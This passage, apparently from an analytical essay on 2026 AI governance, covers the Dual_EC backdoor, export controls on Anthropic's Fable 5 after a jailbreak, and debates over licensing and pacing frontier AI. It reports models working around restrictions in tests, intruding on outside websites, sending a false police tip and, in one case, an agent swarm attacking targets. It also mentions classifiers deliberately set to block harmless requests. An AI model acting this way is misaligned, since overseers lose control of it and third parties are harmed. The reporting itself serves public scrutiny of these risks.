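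Then suspicion about another NSA design proved correct. Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST had approved in 2006, used two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. Its output came from *rQ*, where *r* was a secret number, and its next internal state came from *rP*. Anyone who knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* could multiply the output by *d* to get *rP* and predict all later output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, news reports based on leaked documents indicated that the NSA had put in such a backdoor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts these reports and describes how people then began to ask what else the agency had tampered with. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had replaced one of the points in its products, apparently to use the backdoor themselves.

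In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had traced the curves' seeds to an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer, reproduced the result. The NSA made the seeds during 1997 and 1998, a period of about 63 million seconds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, generously allows the agency sixteen choices for each second, or about a billion in total. With a billion tries, it would have had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion. About half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, for unknown reasons, but this calculation allows for that.

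Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that Dual_EC had made the doubts reasonable. The NSA had explained neither set of numbers, so outsiders could not tell from its silence which design was honest. The practical harm was limited because most specialists already trusted the curves. But Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, and Robinson (2026) makes the same point in *A Good Day for Cryptography* about the infrastructure that depends on them. He now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, which Bernstein designed. The NSA could have prevented most of the suspicion in 2000 by publishing the short program that generated the seeds.

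## How the United States government took a say over AI releases in 2026

Governments lost control of encryption partly because anyone could copy the software. The strongest AI models of 2026 were easier to control because they ran on computers that a few companies owned or rented, and users saw only the models' answers. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department ended all users' access to one of these models.

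### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital can use such a model to find and repair weak points in its network, but criminals can also use it to find weak points to attack. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

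Much of the evidence for the danger came from companies that sold these models and had reason to make them sound powerful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks Mythos 5, which it released in June, above every other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its competitor OpenAI also treated Mythos Preview as the model to match on a test of exploiting flaws. OpenAI reported that its new model did about as well with a third of the output, which meant a second company had reached a similar level within three months.

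Finding flaws was also much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a review of Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Until someone fixes a flaw, anyone else with a similar model may find it, which is a good reason to give defenders a head start.

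At first, the companies decided who counted as a defender. Anthropic picked its partners, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to people protecting critical infrastructure, as Neowin reported. No law specified whom either company should admit, and an organisation that was turned away could complain only to the company that rejected it.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Trump administration's first step was mild. President Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. According to Newsday, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Several prominent technology executives had also reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

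On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model" and, if it was, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The order set no waiting period before a public release.

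The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computers. Secrecy is partly justified because a published test could show attackers what to ask for and let developers tune their models to score below the threshold. But unrepaired software flaws also help the NSA spy. As with the unexplained seeds, outsiders would have to trust the agency's judgment without seeing how it was reached.

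Under another clause of the order, nothing in the same section authorised a mandatory licence. Officials later cited this clause as proof that no company needed permission to release a model. But it did not stop an agency from demanding a licence under some other law, and a separate clause preserved the agencies' existing powers. A further clause ruled out any rights that a company could enforce in court, so nobody could sue the government for violating the licensing clause.

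The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focused more on the risk that the order was too weak. Developers could decline to take part, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about the models on federal computers would also give attackers a new target. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised clients that the order could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

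### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who tricked them slightly would probably still not reach anything dangerous. Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic look for *jailbreaks*, or ways to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. They found none that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks.

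Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Administration officials described this in alarming terms. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* attributes to them a claim that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

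Anthropic disagreed. It tested eight other models on the single exploit and found that all of them could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research told Ma (2026) that the research was not geared towards attacking anyone. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had compared, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The officials gave neither names nor evidence. If Anthropic was right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners could not stop them from getting this particular ability from other models.

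At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from the Commerce Department, "until further notice". The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

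Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. It disagreed that one narrow jailbreak was reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that if the government held every company to that standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

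The two sides also disagree about the phone calls that day. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Someone close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat. This person said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials had asked for Fable 5's removal within 90 minutes without giving any details. Both sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know whom to believe. Even if Anthropic was slow or arrogant, that would not make its model more dangerous.

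### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) pointed out that using one to decide who could use an AI model was unprecedented.

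Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis doubtful. One of the rules Lutnick cited covers military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. The law also treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which makes sense when a company hands over source code. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

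The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model through *distillation*, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese laboratories did this. The law review article responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs.

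On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. The members asked what evidence he had, whether other models on the market could do the same things, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy was not a good reason to refuse to answer. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

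### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic and the government negotiated every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because officials could approve its few users by name. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks.

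Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department forced it off the market.

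Neither side had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

1. how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily someone else could find it

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. It is awkward for companies to write the scale officials will use to judge their products. The FCC also took its telephone limits largely from the industry's own standards, but with the important difference that it put them into public rules.

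Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work together. In a letter quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick cited the company's cooperation as a reason for lifting the controls. The controls had lasted eighteen days, but Anthropic gave no end date for its promises.

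### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready that month, and two White House offices asked it to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as keeping hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

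OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It told the government who the partners were, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials approved customers case by case, using unclear criteria. In OpenAI's tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI admitted that such tests could not cover every way of using the model and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI also objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders too.

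CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Someone familiar with the talks had told the news site Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The official may have been right that no law required OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two products overnight and was unlikely to treat the request as optional.

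### A framework that few people could read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some details came out after officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption spares small developers a review they could hardly afford, but it could become a serious gap if a cheap open model becomes as capable as Mythos, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

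By September, a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read it and open-source developers largely had not. A company that knows how officials will review its models can prepare for the review. Stigler would have expected an established industry to seek this kind of advantage. The large companies benefit from the secrecy whether or not they asked for it.

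The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records in September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had agreed in September to produce documents but then withheld the key ones. Companies did not know how to join the list of trusted partners that could use new models early. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The framework was apparently still secret in early December. Congress had not passed a law to settle the matter, and Amodei was still asking for legislation in November.

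Publishing the NSA's test questions might help attackers, but that is no reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it. The National Research Council's committee made a similar distinction in 1996, when its members with security clearances concluded that people could debate encryption policy without seeing classified information.

### The summer's incidents and the White House accord

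Over the summer, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had broken into or interfered with other organisations' computers during tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls these incidents the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

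Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

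These incidents were better evidence of danger than Amazon's jailbreak, because the models had reached real computers without anyone telling them to. They also exposed a weakness in the June order. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and would probably fall below any threshold based on hacking ability, so the government's early review would not have covered it.

The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, a one-page White House accord that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Its main steps were for each company to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open turning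 these steps into law, and Amodei described it as only a start. The next week Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

Outside auditors would be an improvement if they were free to report what they found. But they would report to the company's own directors, and Boeing's certification staff had shown the risk of having people check a product for the company that sells it. The size of the danger also does not easily explain why officials responded differently in June. They used their harshest power then against a jailbreak that had harmed nobody, but later accepted self-policing after models had intruded on other people's systems. They may have mainly feared foreign adversaries, whom an export rule could at least try to keep out, rather than accidents inside American laboratories.

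### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had been fighting another part of the government since February. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's products out of military systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems within a day of the dispute over Anthropic's terms.

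Both sides appealed to safety. Anthropic wanted to prevent uses it considered dangerous, but this would also have given a private company a say in how an elected government defends the country. The government argued that the armed forces might not be able to rely on a supplier that could influence its model's behaviour. That is a reasonable worry about any software a contractor can alter, though it applies to other AI companies too.

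In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company requested a new hearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

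The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because officials can have a sound security reason and also want to punish a critic. The Pentagon needed a supplier whose terms it could accept, and it could get one by buying elsewhere. Isidor Rabi had made the same point about Oppenheimer, saying that the Atomic Energy Commission could simply have stopped consulting him.

### Emergency response or unwritten licensing

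A defender of the administration can start by noting that Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous for general use, then sold the public a guarded version of the same kind of model. Within three days, outsiders had got past one of the guards. Officials could not know that Friday how serious the flaw was. Waiting could have let criminals use the model against banks or power grids, while acting unnecessarily would have deprived customers of a product for a few weeks. Congress had passed no law for this situation, so officials used an existing one. Both models came back with better protection against the reported technique, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after thirteen days. The alternative was to leave these choices to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are unelected and profit from releasing models.

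Critics reply that the government was running a licensing system while denying it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president had taken control of the standards models must meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them. He had done so without explicit authority from Congress, published rules or a route of appeal. A company cannot easily challenge a refusal if officials insist that no permission is needed. Conner imagines the government letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keeping it from the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but it would be hard to find out because the list of partners is secret. Anthropic also had reason to suspect a grudge, because it was in court against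 the same administration.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This seems right for the first few days. The emergency argument is weaker after that, because the government had time to compare Fable 5 with the models still on sale and explain the result, and an emergency cannot justify withholding the framework months later. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and early July, when two companies waited for officials before releasing their best models. Whether the term fits the autumn is harder to judge, since the rules are secret and companies may be taking part willingly.

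Outsiders could check some of the evidence about how dangerous the models were. A rival company measured its model against Mythos, Amazon tested Fable 5, and a British agency had looked for jailbreaks before the launch. They could not examine the government's reasoning to the same extent. CAISI has the necessary expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so it was not independent in this case. The letter of 12 June became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued. Unless a court or Congress rejects his reading of export law, the department can send the same letter to another company.

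## The dispute over licensing and slowing AI development

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to take Fable 5 off the market. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for a law that would explicitly let the government block a model. By December he had also proposed that companies slow down together and that Congress limit the use of AI to build better AI. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for some way to slow development, and others wanted a single national project or a treaty with China. All these proposals have a safety rationale, but they would give power to different people.

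### A power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed regulating the models the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a certain size to outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or withdraw the model.

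Anthropic had earlier asked only for laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He thought Mythos had changed this by showing that the danger to computer networks was real.

This plan would give power to federal officials and the testers they authorised. Judging whether a model is safe is harder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An FAA engineer can check whether a wing breaks under a known load, but in June Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. People also use AI models to write, argue and study politics, so an official who can block a model has more opportunity for political abuse than one who can ground an aircraft. Amodei recognised this danger and wanted to limit the power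 to the four risks. He also thought the most powerful systems might eventually need stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials.

His plan for other countries would concentrate power further. Democracies would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to countries outside their coalition. Membership would be voluntary, but the few countries that control the supply of chips would gain considerable influence over everyone else.

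### A pact between companies

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once. It did not say who should decide when to use them.

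Amodei (2026) was more specific that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer.

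Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also wanted a narrow waiver from American antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. The government would have to permit the talks but not join them. The companies would then have the power to decide together how fast their own industry moved.

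American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pact to stop developing new models looks very similar. If three companies agreed to release nothing for six months, even out of fear for humanity, their customers would keep paying for old models and none of the companies would have to worry about the others releasing a better one.

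The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law.

A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, but its rivals can carry on. A formal pact with inspections and penalties would be more effective, but these features would help prove in court that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, but he opposes a general exemption for AI companies. In his view, the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because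 companies obeying a law would not be conspiring. This would also leave the decision with elected legislators instead of the companies.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. His most original proposal concerned *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies already do this in small ways, such as having a model write code to filter data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor without human help, the successor would build another, and nobody would understand the result.

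Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. If a company trained such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would mean its researchers had to use the previous model half the time. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally, whereas the June proposal had covered only models offered to others.

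Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to calculate that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). These figures are very uncertain because they depend on how quickly AI can improve itself, which nobody has seen it do without human help. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which by the same model would gain two to four weeks if it continued. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

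If these estimates are even roughly right, a 90-day wait would do little to slow AI. The agency's greater power would be its discretion to extend the wait, for example from three months to a year, without a vote in Congress.

### A single project or a treaty

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match or surpass people at nearly every mental task. Some supporters of such a project want to merge the leading companies' work into it. American companies would then stop racing one another, and the government could guard the models as carefully as it guards nuclear weapons. The president and the project's managers would gain more power than under any of Amodei's proposals, because nobody else in the country would have a comparable system.

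In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They agreed that it would end the race between American companies but thought it might intensify the race with China. They also considered the effect on security unclear, since a single project would be easier to guard but a more attractive target for spies.

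Lifland thinks an American slowdown would be too short to make AI safe, because he expects the safety research to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Scher and colleagues drafted such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some research.

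The draft would require each side to let in the other's inspectors, which is the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Chips, at least, can be tracked much as uranium can, because few factories can make the best ones and inspectors can count them. The ban on research would be much harder to enforce, as secrecy about nuclear physics was.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest general argument for central control. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but could not uninvent the technology if it did.

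Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easier to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes his suggestions, which include governments banning glass and societies fighting nuclear civil wars. Bostrom's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

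1. Some technology that people may eventually invent could make mass destruction easy.
2. At present the police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make all governments cooperate.
3. People's motives vary so widely that someone would use the technology. If one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to such a technology, and stopping all research is unrealistic.
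5. Changing people's motives would not be enough either, because a single exception could be fatal.
6. The remaining protections are policing that can stop almost any attack before it happens and a global authority that can make governments cooperate.

*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the argument, says Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while officials watched for signs of an attack.

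Bostrom did not recommend building this system. He left open whether the hypothesis was true, and argued only that, if true, it would be a reason for surveillance and global government, not that this reason would outweigh the costs. He warned that creating the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use them. A harmful group could gain control of a world government, and no rival state would be left to resist it or show that another policy worked better.

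Bostrom's argument is powerful because it doesn't require anyone to exaggerate a danger or most people to be wicked. But it assumes that defence is nearly impossible, which will be true of only some uses of AI. A company can repair a flaw in its software before criminals find it. Nobody can patch a human body in the same way, and Amodei thinks attackers may have a strong advantage with biological weapons. Bostrom's argument also supports control over anyone who might cause a catastrophe, and that could include the officials and executives who run the most powerful AI systems.

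### Who would have the full models

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, published an early objection to licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in July 2023. He argued that it would give a few companies and governments the full models, which they could retrain for any purpose and use without safeguards, while everyone else would have a limited consumer product. The more powerful AI turned out to be, the more power this would give those companies and governments. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

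His prediction looks more accurate after 2026, when selected partners had Mythos and the public got a version with more safeguards. His remedy works less well for a model that can find thousands of software flaws, because punishing a hacker after an attack does not restore a hospital's records. Some unequal access for a few months may therefore be justified, provided the defenders use that time to fix the flaws.

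Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in November 2025 that American companies were keeping their research discoveries private while Chinese laboratories published theirs, and that the United States could lose its lead as a result. A licensing system could make this secrecy worse by giving companies another reason to keep academics away from their best models. It could also reduce safety, since academics are among the people most likely to find a flaw that a company has missed.

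### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation, because all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic could abandon them when they became inconvenient. He is especially sceptical of outside evaluators who work inside the company. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

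Amodei had cited as a precedent the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept these supervisors only because the law requires them. This is a good objection to Anthropic's voluntary scheme but a weaker one to the legislation Amodei proposed. In September he called on governments to make other companies follow Anthropic, and in November he proposed making the evaluators mandatory for every frontier company. A mandate would stop a company from dismissing an awkward evaluator, but it would not solve the problem of pay.

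Other critics also want regulation but do not trust the companies to write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying none is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they accept safety talks and suggest a structure for them. "Ruse" seems too strong, because Felstead does not work for an AI company and also thinks a pact to pause could be illegal. But a broad exemption could easily become cover for ordinary collusion, especially if no official attended the talks.

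### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objects to the whole project of licensing. In a remark quoted by the Washington Examiner, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He expects rules that only a large company can easily follow, and these would remove start-ups and open models as competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his further prediction of long queues of models waiting for approval while China faced no such delay. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, and people complain about its queues.)

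Amodei replied that he tries to propose measures that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws he has supported exempt companies with low revenue or cheaper models. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates sandwich shops more heavily than the federal government regulates AI companies, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly helpful, because opening a restaurant does not require billions of dollars' worth of computers.

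In October the essayist Scott Alexander gave three reasons to reject the wider accusation that AI companies invented the danger to help their businesses (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026).

Experts without ties to the companies are also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, began campaigning publicly about the risks in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and says he is not worried. Several employees have also given up large sums of money to leave AI companies and warn the public.

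The founders also had these fears before they started their companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped that competing developers could be made to cooperate. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei was therefore proposing something like the September plan years before he had a company that could profit from it.

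Alexander's third reason is that the supposed plot would be very stupid. This seems right about the cruder versions, because a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits and protests, and may get stricter rules than it wanted.

Together these are convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, and the views of independent experts are also some evidence that the danger is real. But none of this shows who would benefit from any particular law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that industry's influence over American AI policy could lead to regulatory capture. Capture can happen even when everyone involved is honest. In Yandle's example, Baptists sincerely supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers profited from those laws. A researcher can believe that AI might cause extinction and still oppose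 giving Anthropic or the president more control over it.

The proposals would probably affect competition in different ways. A mandatory test costing $20 million per model could ruin a start-up but would hardly affect Anthropic, whose annualized revenue in August was about $65 billion. An exemption for smaller models would protect the start-up only until it tried to compete at the frontier, when it would have to pay for the test. A pact between the leading companies could be worse for competition, because each could keep its position without outdoing the others. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would probably help weaker companies by giving them time to catch up. Sacks's accusation therefore fits the pact better than the waiting period.

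### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

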